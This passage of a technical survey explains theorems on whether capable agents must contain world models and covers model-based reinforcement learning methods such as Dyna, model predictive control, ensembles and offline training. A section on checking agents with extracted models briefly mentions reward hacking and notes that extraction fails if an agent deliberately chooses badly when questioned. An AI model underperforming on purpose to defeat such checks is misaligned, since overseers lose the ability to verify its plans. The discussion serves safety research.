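Asking the same agent about deeper goals reduced the error only up to a point. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the error halved between depths 10 and 50 but barely changed after that, probably because the rest came from the agents' own inaccurate knowledge of the environment, which no method of questioning can correct. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so these agents had seen each one about 100 times on average. Even with perfect counting, an estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 observations would be off by about 0.03.

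These agents had explicit world models. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, although the extraction method used only its choices. The experiment shows that the method can recover a world model from an agent designed to have one. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one, which was the question about systems such as Gato and RT-2. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, have since extracted accurate models from model-free agents with a different method that also uses the agents' estimates of future reward.

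### Containing a model and using it

The paper appeared in the conference proceedings as *General agents need world models*, but the preprint's title has "contain" instead of "need", which is closer to what the theorem proves. The agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition function, but the agent itself may never reconstruct it.

A table of memorized choices shows the difference. In the corridor, 50 combinations with ten values of k each make 500 either-or goals. An agent could store the right first action for each goal, along with the twenty directions that take it from any position to any other. It would perform optimally on all 500 goals, and an observer could recover every transition probability to the accuracy that ten tries allow. Yet the agent would act only by looking up entries in this table, which it might have built by trial and error without estimating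 any probabilities.

Nobody could store such a table for a large environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. The LessWrong essay *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* similarly argues that an infinite look-up table could imitate any agent in principle, but real systems have limited memory. An agent that handles a vast range of goals with limited memory probably computes its choices from something more compact, and a transition function is an obvious candidate. This argument makes planning plausible, but it isn't part of the proof. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't show how the agent uses the model, or whether it plans with it.

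The extraction can also miss a model that an agent has. An agent might predict accurately but plan badly, and so fail at too many goals for its choices to be informative. Chu and colleagues recommend keeping the world model and the planner separate because a failure could come from wrong predictions or from poor use of good ones. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can't easily tell which caused the failure. Researchers who examine a network's internal activity may find knowledge that its behaviour doesn't reveal.

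The theorem is about the true transition function, which the policy must reflect because the agent succeeds in the real environment. If the observer instead assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is wrong. This version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't help prove that agents need one.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, and that this removes a key motivation for model-free training. The theorem does undermine the hope that agents could become general without having to learn how their environment works. In a lay summary of *General agents need world models*, they write that there is "no capability without understanding", and infer that an agent's abilities will be limited wherever the environment is too complex to model. But the theorem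 only shows that a general agent contains a model, and doesn't compare ways of learning one. Training a policy directly might still be the easiest way, even if nobody ever separates the model from the policy.

They also suggest that the theorem could explain why systems trained on simple tasks are sometimes good at others. If a small set of goals forces an agent to learn the whole transition function, the agent has enough information, in principle, to pursue any other goal. The agent with the table has that information too, but it couldn't pursue a new kind of goal if the observer gave it one. To generalize, an agent also needs a way to use the information.

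### Checking an agent with a model extracted from it

Several proposals for making AI safe depend on an accurate model of the environment. People could run an agent's plan as a rollout in such a model and look for harmful results before letting the agent act. Richens and colleagues worry that model-free agents may become capable in environments that people can't model themselves. Their theorem offers a possible remedy, because people could extract the missing model from a sufficiently capable agent. On their conference poster, they say that the extracted model could be used to verify the agent's "plans and behavior". The model would also become more accurate as the agent got better at long-term goals. They consider this fortunate because they expect long-term goals to lead to problems such as reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

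The method is hard to scale because it requires so many questions. Letcher and colleagues calculate that it requires the agent to be competent at a number of goals equal to the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions and a depth of 50, that is already 100,000 goals. A screen of ten by ten black or white pixels can show about 10³⁰ different images, so an observer could never go through the transitions one at a time. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work.

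The observer also has to describe the states. Each question names a starting state, an action and a result, and an agent can answer only if its goals can include them. Existing robot policies take instructions such as "put the cup in the sink", and nobody has shown that they can act on a goal like "succeed at most eight times out of ten". The problem is worse in environments that people don't understand, because they may not know which states to ask about. An extracted model would be most valuable in those environments.

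Rare events matter more to safety than to average accuracy. A model with only small errors in its probabilities could still omit a 1% chance of a crash, so a plan that looked safe in a rollout might still lead to one.

Finally, the guarantee holds only if the agent is competent at the either-or goals. An observer who tests this by watching the agent make ten tries can estimate the probability directly from the number of successes, without the theorem. Extraction would therefore be most useful where such tests are too dangerous or expensive, but the observer would then have to infer the agent's competence from how it does on other goals. The method would also fail if the agent deliberately chose badly when questioned, since its choices would no longer reflect what it could achieve.

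## What weaker agents must know, and what the proofs leave out

Richens and colleagues' theorem covers deterministic agents that see the whole state and do well at every goal up to a given depth. Real agents rarely meet these conditions. More recent theorems relax them and show how much an agent can leave unlearned. All of these theorems build on an idea from a much older one, which proves far less than its title suggests.

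### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. They concluded that the brain, to the extent that it keeps its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the paper has more than 1,700 citations, and people still debate whether it proves the claim in its title.

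In the paper, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the outcome's entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.

All the responses an optimal regulator gives to a particular state must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would make the outcome more predictable, so the regulator would not be optimal. An optimal regulator would therefore do equally well with a rule that assigns one response to each state.

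Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its responses as a function of the system's states. They call this regulator a model for that reason, but such a function is only a deterministic policy. It needn't contain any prediction of what a response would do.

For example, take a corridor without a slippery floor, and let the outcome be the agent's position after four moves. A regulator that goes right four times ends at position 5 wherever it starts, so the entropy is zero and the regulator is optimal. Its response is a constant rule, which is enough for "right four times" to count as a model of the corridor. "Left four times" counts too, because entropy doesn't measure whether an outcome is good.

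Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators aren't models even in this sense, because they are needlessly complicated. They also saw that "model" has so many meanings that one could make almost any claim true "simply by adjusting the definitions". Richens and Everitt (2024) remark in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that "some imagination is needed" to get the usual lesson from the theorem.

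The difference matters because the title has apparent counterexamples. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers in artificial life, who study simple lifelike systems, have built many that perform tasks with no apparent model. The theorem gives no reason to think that these systems predict anything.

### Adapting to a changed environment

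Richens and Everitt prove a more precise result about an agent that keeps the same goal while its environment changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but gets no practice under the new conditions before making decisions.

Suppose the doctor's old ward had 100 patients:

| | Fever | No fever |
|---|---|---|
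| Infected | 30 | 10 |
| Not infected | 20 | 40 |

Of the 50 patients without a fever, 20% were infected. In the new ward, everyone has taken a drug that suppresses fever. If infection causes fever, the drug only hides the symptom, and 40% of the patients are infected, as before. If fever instead made people prone to infection, the drug would reduce the infection rate to 20%. The table would be the same in both cases, so the doctor couldn't tell which is true by seeing more patients in the old ward.

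An observer can work out the doctor's answer from the doctor's decisions. In a hypothetical ward, a share q of the patients have taken the drug and researchers have deliberately infected the rest. The doctor has to guess whether each patient is infected without examining anyone. If x is the infection rate among those who took the drug, the infected share of the ward is qx + (1 − q). A good doctor guesses "infected" as long as this share is more than half. A doctor who switches to "not infected" when q passes 0.83 is relying on x = 0.4, and one who switches at 0.625 is relying on x = 0.2.

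Richens and Everitt's proof uses switching points like these. They represent the environment as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The changes they consider are interventions that alter a variable without depending on the others, and random mixtures of such interventions. If an agent chooses optimally after every such change, then in almost every environment an observer can reconstruct all the arrows and probabilities upstream of the agent's utility, its measure of success. This includes causal relations between variables that the agent never observes. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains that, intuitively, the agent has to take account of whatever influences its utility, then of whatever influences those influences, and so on.

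An observer can recover an approximate causal network from an agent with small regret. The network's error grows in proportion to the regret, and the observer may miss weak causes. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for an agent to choose well after such changes.

An agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment may not need to know the causal relations between parts of the same state. A transition function predicts fever and infection together, as parts of one next state, and it can be the same whichever causes the other. Nayebi (2026) therefore notes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that recovering a transition function doesn't, in general, reveal these relations. The doctor needs to know them only when something changes fever or infection without the usual effect on the other.

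The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, just as the doctor's guess doesn't change who is infected, so it excludes most robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect the environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and transforms products. The other demanding assumption is that the agent can cope with interventions on every variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can cope with fewer interventions to reveal a less complete model.

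### Agents that randomize or can't see the state

The extraction method in the 2025 theorem relies on the agent always making the same first choice for a given goal. Cifuentes extends it to agents that randomize by having the observer use the probability of each choice. In the corridor, the observer raises k as before and finds the last value at which the agent is at least as likely to choose "more than k successes" as "at most k".

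This works only if the failure rate δ is below one half. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the alternatives and then carries out its choice perfectly. If F is the probability of at most k successes, the agent succeeds with probability ½F + ½(1 − F) = ½, whatever F is. The best possible agent succeeds with probability at most 1, so the coin-tosser always achieves at least half of the best possible rate, even though we can learn nothing about F from its choices.

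The guarantee below one half is weaker than the guarantee for a deterministic agent. The table shows the largest possible error when the true probability is 0.8 and the goals have depth 501.

| Failure rate δ | Deterministic agent | Randomizing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.038 |
| 0.4 | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| 0.49 | 0.035 | 0.085 |

Cifuentes suggests that randomizing can partly replace understanding. For example, a fast randomized test for prime numbers relies on simpler mathematics than the best-known deterministic one.

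Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, or none of it. A blind agent in the corridor can complete its ten tries by moving at random, because it will eventually take "right" at position 3 ten times. Each try succeeds with probability 0.8. The agent needs to know that probability only to choose its first action, and it could achieve the goal without ever finding out that it had.

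Cifuentes admits the "weirdness" of this result, which arises because the goals refer to states the agent can't see. If the goals referred only to observations, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about how its environment works. The result might also fail if slow agents were penalized, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal. We can therefore learn little from it about what an agent with poor sensors needs to know in practice.

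### Agents that do well on average

Nayebi drops the requirement that the agent do well at every goal. The agent may randomize, and only its average regret over the either-or goals has to be small. The bound on the average error in the recovered probabilities then has two main terms. As the number of tries grows, one term shrinks, but the other depends on the average regret and doesn't, so the bound never falls below the average regret.

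The guarantee is loose. For an average regret of 4% and 250 tries per goal, it caps the average error at a little under 0.2. Richens and colleagues recovered much more accurate models than that from their experimental agents, which were also reliable only on average. Even when the average error is low, the model can be seriously wrong about a single transition.

Nayebi's result about memory is more informative about agents that can't see the whole state. Take again the corridor agent that senses only whether there is a wall beside it, and compare two histories:

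- It senses a wall, goes right and senses no wall. It must have started at position 1, so it is now at position 2.
- It senses a wall, goes left and senses no wall. It must have started at position 5, so it is now at position 4.

The agent now has to bet on whether it would sense a wall after going right. From position 2 it never would, while from position 4 it would with probability 0.8. Its latest observation is "no wall" in both cases, so an agent that remembers only that observation has to bet the same way each time. Always betting on "no wall" wins every time at position 2 but only 20% of the time at position 4, where the best bet wins 80%. The agent's regret is therefore zero at position 2 and 75% at position 4. The average, 37.5%, is the lowest that any policy without memory can achieve.

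Nayebi proves this for partially observed environments in general. If two histories call for opposite bets with high confidence, an agent that stores them as the same memory must have substantial regret, so an agent with low regret must remember what distinguishes them. Nayebi calls such memory "belief-like" because it must preserve the differences that calculating the probabilities would reveal, though the agent needn't store the probabilities themselves.

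Bets of this kind show only whether an event is more or less likely than not. To recover the probability, the observer has to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and then vary that chance. If the agent switches from the event to the lottery when the lottery's chance passes 0.8, it is treating the event as 80% likely. Nayebi proves that the agent's predictions can be recovered if its average regret over many such offers is low. Unlike Cifuentes's method, this one uses only bets on things the agent could observe.

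Some knowledge is unavailable even to a perfect agent. Nayebi's proof uses an example equivalent to two machines, each with two buttons, a light and a hidden coin that it tosses at every press. In the first machine, pressing either button turns on the light if the coin lands heads. In the second, button A turns on the light if the coin lands heads, and button B does so if it lands tails. On both machines, each button turns on the light half of the time, so the machines have the same transition function.

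Suppose someone presses A and the light comes on, which means the coin landed heads. If they had pressed B instead, the light would have come on in the first machine but not in the second. An agent could be optimal at every goal in the theorem without being able to tell whether B would have worked, because the answer never affects how likely it is to succeed. Answering counterfactual questions about particular past episodes, like the one about the car pulling out of a side street, therefore generally requires more than a transition function. The exception is an environment without chance, where the transition function determines exactly what each action would have done.

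### How much success at one goal reveals

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an agent that is perfect at a single goal. Its reward depends on the state, and its policy assigns one action to each state, so with n states and m actions there are mⁿ possible policies. An observer initially treats all transition functions as equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal.

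In almost every environment, exactly one policy is optimal, because a tie would require an exact coincidence between probabilities. Each policy is also optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. If "always go right" is optimal in one environment, swapping the effects of the two actions in every state makes "always go left" optimal, because it now does exactly what "always go right" did before. A swap of this kind is possible for any two policies, so their shares must be equal.

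Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to one part in mⁿ. In bits, this is

log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m.

The result holds for any reward that differs between at least two states, whether the agent maximizes its total reward over a fixed period, its long-run average reward, or a sum that gives later rewards less weight.

The environment in Richens and colleagues' experiment has 20 states and 5 actions, so the policy carries 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. The transition function has 1,900 free probabilities, 19 for each of the 100 combinations of state and action, since the twentieth is determined by the other 19. Learning one independent yes-or-no fact about each free probability would take 1,900 bits. A perfect policy for one reward is therefore compatible with many different environments.

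Optimal policies for ten different rewards could carry at most ten times as much information as a policy for one, or about 464 bits. It would take at least 41 rewards to reach 1,900 bits. The 2025 theorem recovers a detailed model because its goals separately test each of the 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Richens and Everitt's agent has only one goal, but having to achieve it under a vast range of conditions has a similar effect. An agent needs detailed knowledge when it faces many choices that depend on different facts about its environment, and success at one goal under fixed conditions involves too few such choices.

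Harwood and colleagues' calculation applies only to exactly optimal agents that see the whole state and have no memory. They leave nearly optimal agents to future work.

### Artificial goals, changing environments and untested distinctions

One objection to the recovery theorems is that they rely on goals nobody would want a robot to have, such as succeeding "at most eight times out of ten". Harwood and colleagues call these goals "unnatural", so they chose ordinary rewards. Cifuentes responds by simplifying the goals. A choice between unbroken runs, which Richens and colleagues used in their experiment, is enough to recover the transition function from a deterministic agent. The error also falls faster as the goals get deeper, so halving it takes goals only a little more than twice as deep, instead of four times as deep.

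These goals are still artificial. Practical goals sometimes depend on probabilities, as when the maintenance robot decides whether to attempt a repair or look for an engineer, but they test only the probabilities that affect such decisions. The theorems don't show that a robot that is good at housework has a detailed model of everything in the house.

Another objection is that real environments aren't finite and don't stay the same. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) address change by studying an agent that moves between environments without being told which one it is in. Suppose a wiring fault sometimes swaps the effects of "left" and "right", and the agent starts at position 1 and wants to reach position 5. At position 3, it must choose "right" if the wiring is sound and "left" if it isn't, so it must remember what its earlier moves did. Yamin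 and colleagues prove that any agent that does nearly as well as possible in both environments must have different memories in each when they require different actions. Their proof doesn't require a finite number of states.

They also show that an approximate transition function for each environment can be recovered from the agent's memory. But they assume that the memory already contains enough information to predict how well each action would do at a set of one-step test goals, which is much of the conclusion.

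With Nayebi's lottery method, the observer doesn't need to list the states, because they can ask about one history and one future event at a time. Nayebi suggests using the method on advanced AI agents in open-ended settings, although the proof assumes a finite environment. None of these results recovers a complete model of a world that is both unlimited and changing.

The most general objection is that an agent needn't track distinctions that don't matter for its goals. In the corridor, an agent whose only goal is to reach position 5 can ignore how slippery the floor is. Baltieri and colleagues make a similar point with the hidden coin: a model limited to the interactions an agent actually has can be far smaller than a model of the whole environment.

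Nayebi accepts this and concludes that what an agent must know always depends on its tasks. The strength of the claim that a general agent needs a world model therefore depends on what "general" means. An agent that can handle every either-or goal needs a detailed transition function, while one that can handle a long list of household chores may need only fragments of one. The household agent may still have learned more than its chores require, since the theorems set only a minimum on what an agent knows.

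## Learning a model from experience and planning with it

The recovery theorems set a minimum on what a capable agent must know, however it learned it. Model-based reinforcement learning trains an explicit world model, so nobody has to infer from the agent's behaviour whether it has one. Learned models are always somewhat wrong, which makes them difficult to use in practice.

Most model-based agents repeat the same loop:

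1. The agent acts in the environment, at first more or less at random.
2. It records each transition: the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
3. It trains a predictor on the transitions recorded so far.
4. It uses the predictor to improve its choices, then goes back to acting.

The repetition matters because a better policy reaches new states. A robot that falls over every time it tries to walk records almost no data about walking, so its first model can't predict walking well.

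### Training a one-step predictor

The usual objective, which Zhu sets out, is to choose the weights θ that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible:

maximize Σ log P_θ(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over all recorded transitions. In the slippery corridor, forty-one of fifty attempts at "right" from position 3 led to position 4. If the model gives a successful move the probability p, those attempts contribute 41 log p + 9 log(1 − p) to the sum, which is largest at p = 0.82. For a table, then, the objective gives the same answer as counting. A neural network has to fit every transition with one set of weights, so it also makes predictions for states it has never seen, with no guarantee that they are right.

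Some models output a single next state instead of probabilities, and training minimizes the squared distance between the predicted and recorded states. On the same fifty attempts, the best single prediction is the average, 3.82, which isn't a position in the corridor.

### Dyna: learning from imagined steps

One use for a model is to generate extra experience. Richard Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described a class of systems called Dyna that learn from real and imagined transitions in the same way. The version called Dyna-Q stores a value Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each transition, it adjusts the value:

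Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Here r is the reward, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and β sets the size of the adjustment. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Between real steps, Dyna-Q picks a state and an action, looks up the model's prediction, and applies the same rule as if the transition had happened.

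Take the corridor without the slippery floor. Reaching position 5 earns 10 and ends the trip, γ is 0.9, β is 1, and all values start at zero. On its first trip, the agent happens to go right four times. The first three moves teach it nothing, because they lead to positions whose values are still zero. The fourth sets Q(4, right) to 10. The model now contains four transitions, and the agent can replay them:

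- from position 3, "right" leads to 4, so Q(3, right) becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9
- from position 2, "right" leads to 3, so Q(2, right) becomes 8.1
- from position 1, "right" leads to 2, so Q(1, right) becomes 7.29

At the start of its second trip, the agent compares 7.29 for "right" with 0 for "left" and goes right. Without the imagined steps, both values would be zero and it would have to guess. If the agent picks at random which of the four transitions to imagine, it needs twelve imagined steps on average to carry the reward's value back to position 1.

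Sutton tested an earlier version of Dyna, which stored its policy separately, in a maze on a six-by-nine grid. With 100 imagined steps for each real one, it generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, it already had directions for many squares, while a system without imagined steps had learned the right direction for only one. By the end of that trip, Dyna's directions reached almost back to the start.

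### Model predictive control: planning at each decision

An agent can also use its model when choosing an action. In model predictive control, the procedure behind LeCun's Mode-2, the agent simulates many action sequences, carries out the first action of the best one, and then plans again.

Suppose a robot at A wants to reach C.

| D | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B (puddle) | C (goal) |

Each move costs 1, entering the puddle costs another 5, and reaching C earns 10 and ends the task. A move into a wall leaves the robot where it is. If the robot looks four moves ahead, it has 4⁴ = 256 sequences to compare, including these:

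| Plan | Predicted total |
|---|---|
| right, right | 10 − 2 − 5 = 3 |
| up, right, right, down | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| up, right, down, right | 10 − 4 − 5 = 1 |

The second plan is the best of all 256, so the robot goes up to D and plans again from there. If its wheels had slipped and left it at A, it would have planned again from A.

A robot that looked only two or three moves ahead would drive through the puddle, because the dry route takes four moves. Looking further ahead can reveal better plans, but it requires longer rollouts and more computation. Ten moves would give over a million possible sequences, and a robot arm that can move by any amount has infinitely many, so planners usually test a sample. The cross-entropy method, for example, tries random sequences, keeps the best few, tries new ones similar to those, and repeats.

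Model predictive control plans each time the robot has to act, while Dyna does much of its computation beforehand and then only looks up stored values. Planning at each decision makes it easier to change goals. If the goal moved from C to F, model predictive control would need only the new rewards. A Dyna agent would also have to revise its stored values, though it could do so from imagined steps.

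### Compounding error

Suppose a model predicts the next state correctly 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, the probability that every step of a 50-step rollout is correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Over 100 steps, this falls to about 37%. For a 50-step rollout to be fully correct 95% of the time, the model would need a per-step accuracy of about 99.9%.

Errors usually aren't independent, though. After one mistake, the model's next input may be unlike anything in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely. In some environments, however, later moves can make up for a mistake. An agent that keeps going right in the corridor ends up at position 5 even if the model predicts one of the moves incorrectly.

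*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound for environments without chance whose states are lists of numbers. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step. Let L be the most by which one step of the real environment can multiply the distance between two nearby states. At each step, the rollout's existing error grows by at most a factor of L, and the model adds at most ε. After k steps, the error is therefore at most

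ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

For ε = 0.01, the bound has these values:

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

Small differences in starting position soon disappear for a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl, as in the first row, but grow for a pole balanced on end, as in the last. The bound requires the one-step error to stay below ε in every state the rollout visits, which is hard to ensure once the rollout leaves the training data.

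Prediction errors can compound within a few steps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, on nine simulated tasks, agents trained with one-step models did clearly worse as their rollouts grew from one step to five. Models that predicted the whole sequence at once avoided the problem because they didn't feed their predictions back in. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on flying drones, measures compounding by comparing a model's error in a rollout with its error when it receives the true state at every step. The gap was much smaller for a model that predicted a latent state than for one that predicted the drone's physical state.

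### Model exploitation

A planner can make a model's errors more harmful. It searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, and a plan can rank first because it is good or because its predicted reward is too high.

The grid of six squares has 20 combinations of a square and a move, leaving out the goal. Suppose the model predicts 19 of them correctly. The robot has never tried "left" at A, and the model wrongly predicts that this move leads straight to C. Although the model is 95% accurate, the planner chooses a plan that relies on its one wrong prediction. The plan has a predicted total of 9, but it sends the robot into the wall.

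A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate will also tend to overestimate its value when the model's errors are small and average out to zero. Suppose it compares 100 plans that are all worth 5, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 7.5 on average, so the agent will expect about 2.5 more than it gets. With 10,000 plans, the gap grows to nearly 3.9. *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares the problem to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that an image classifier gets them wrong.

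*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is better in reality. The paper proves that if the agent can choose among all policies that randomize, or even just among all those that are nearly optimal, any model that ranks these policies incorrectly is exploitable, unless it rates them all the same. Apart from that exception, a model that overlooks a difference between two policies must also reverse the order of some other pair.

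Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before one larger than a chosen size ε becomes possible. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the safe horizon is

H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ],

where δ is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities for any state and action. H is measured in effective steps, 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to ten. If a corridor model is wrong only in using 0.82 instead of 0.8, δ is 0.02. Allowing reversals worth up to one step's maximum reward (ε = 1) gives a safe horizon of about 8. For δ = 0.01 it is 11, and for δ = 0.0001 it is 101, so planning about ten times as far ahead takes a model a hundred times as accurate. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many environments will allow longer plans.

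Researchers often look for model exploitation by subtracting the reward an agent received from the reward its model predicted. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences on one simulated task, probably because its planner used short rollouts and replanned at every step. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), predicted reward exceeded received reward for every planner, by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 when planning 30 steps ahead. But the gap was nearly the same for planners that searched in different ways, and the training method already made estimates of later rewards high, so the gap alone doesn't show that a planner is exploiting its model.

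### Ensembles, penalties, short rollouts and fresh data

One way to find out where a model is unreliable is to train an ensemble of models on the same data, since they tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) combined PETS, the best-known early example, with model predictive control. Each network in PETS outputs a probability distribution over next states. For each action sequence, the planner simulates many copies of the agent and draws each copy's next state from the networks' predictions (*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, 2020). The spread within one network's predictions represents chance, such as slipping on a slick floor, and the disagreement between networks represents a lack of data.

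On a simulated two-legged runner called half-cheetah, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than one leading model-free method and 125 times fewer than another. It also matched the final performance of model-free methods on several tasks. These results support LeCun's argument that a world model reduces the experience an agent needs, at least in simulations like these.

Suppose one network in an ensemble of five predicts that "left" from A in the grid leads to C, while the other four correctly predict a wall. The plan "left, right, right" is then worth 9 according to one network and 2 according to the other four. The average is 3.4, so the planner chooses the dry route, which is worth 6. If three of the five make the mistake, the average rises to 6.2 and the robot drives into the wall. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement, such as the standard deviation of the five totals, lowers 6.2 to about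 2.8, and the planner chooses the dry route again. If all five networks make the same mistake, neither averaging nor a penalty helps.

*Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes two methods from 2020 that use uncertainty in this way. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted rewards, and MOReL discourages the agent from entering regions where the model is uncertain. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, points out that such methods keep the agent where the model is already reliable, so they miss any improvement that lies beyond the data. Another remedy, which Janner and colleagues proposed in 2019, is to start many short rollouts from recorded states instead of running a few long ones from the beginning. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, a five-step rollout is fully correct about 95% of the time, and the starting points can still cover the whole task.

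An agent that can still act in the real environment can collect new data. A single attempt to go left from A reveals the wall, which the model can then learn from. An error is harder to correct when the model wrongly rules out a good move. If it predicts that the robot can't go up from A, the planner will send the robot through the puddle for a total of 3, and the robot will never try the move that would show that the model is wrong.

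Sutton tested the agents by changing a maze after they had learned it. When he blocked the short route, Dyna-Q agents reliably found a longer one after about 800 steps. When he opened a shortcut, only agents with an exploration bonus found it. The bonus made an action more attractive the longer the agent had gone without trying it. Agents with the bonus also kept checking routes that hadn't changed, so they earned slightly less reward before the shortcut opened.

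Exploration of this kind is too dangerous for a car on the road, so SAFER stages the failures a planner would otherwise have to discover and has an expert label them. It then keeps retraining the model on the states the planner reaches.

### Long rollouts without penalties

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings and can't collect new data. The standard advice is to use short rollouts and penalize uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) challenges both parts of this advice.

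A choice between two options illustrates the drawback of penalizing an agent for actions whose outcomes are uncertain. One option gives a reward half of the time, and the recordings cover only that option. The models in an ensemble disagree roughly ten times as much about the other. With a large enough penalty, an agent always takes the familiar option, however good the other is. An agent trained on the ensemble's whole range of predictions, without a penalty, tries the unfamiliar option briefly and then settles on the better one. It loses slightly if the unfamiliar option is worse and gains a lot if it is much better.

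A short rollout has to use a learned value, like Dyna's Q, to estimate all the rewards after it stops, and such values tend to be too high for actions missing from the data. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value at the end of a rollout keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 13% after 200. Longer rollouts therefore rely less on these values and more on the model.

The NEUBAY agent uses an ensemble of 100 networks and can run rollouts as long as a full episode. It stops a rollout early if the networks' predictions differ from each other more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. The networks also rescale their internal activity at each step, which limits how far a predicted state can move at once. Without this rescaling, predictions for half-cheetah diverged after about ten steps, whereas many rollouts with it ran for hundreds of steps.

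Ni and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. The table shows average scores on twelve datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 80.1 |
| 20 networks | 71.6 |
| 5 networks | 65.9 |
| Moderate uncertainty penalty (0.2) | 80.4 |
| Large uncertainty penalty (5.0) | 57.4 |
| Stops above the 99th percentile of disagreement in the data | 45.1 |
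| Stops above the 90th percentile | 22.5 |

Stopping rollouts sooner hurt performance the most, and the agents that failed had greatly overestimated their future rewards. Shorter rollouts are therefore not always safer, because the value estimates that replace the missing steps can be less accurate than the model's predictions.

The case against penalties is weaker. The best method that used explicit caution averaged 83.6 on the same twelve datasets. On six datasets in which a four-legged robot navigated a maze, the best cautious model-based method scored 64.9 and NEUBAY scored 28.8. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY nearly doubled its score on one hopping dataset, from 54.2 to 105.8, but lowered its score on the mazes. Ni and colleagues also tuned some settings separately for each dataset by testing the agents in the true environment, as is usual in the field. An agent that had only recordings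 couldn't be tuned this way, so there would be no direct way to find out whether a penalty would help.

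## Training an agent on imagined experience

The Dyna agent learned from imagined transitions between the squares of a small maze. An agent that sees only a screen or a camera image needs a model that compresses images, predicts how they will change and stays accurate long enough for the agent to learn useful behaviour. Since 2018, researchers have trained agents inside such models to play increasingly difficult games.

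### Practising inside a learned game

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent built from three networks. An image compressor turned each frame of a game into a short code of 32 or 64 numbers. A recurrent network predicted the next code from the current code, the action and its memory of earlier frames. A controller chose each action using a weighted sum of the code and the predictor's memory. The compressor and the predictor had several million weights between them and learned from 10,000 episodes of random play. The controller for a car-racing game had only 867 weights, few enough to train by evolution, which means trying many slightly different controllers and building on the best.

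Solving the car-racing game required an average of 900 points over 100 random tracks. A controller given only the code for the current frame averaged 632 and wobbled on sharp corners. When also given the predictor's memory, it averaged 906, compared with 838 for the best earlier result. However, this controller trained in the real game, without running the predictor forward. A single frame doesn't show how fast a car is moving, so the memory may have helped by recording the recent past, even if it held no information about the future.

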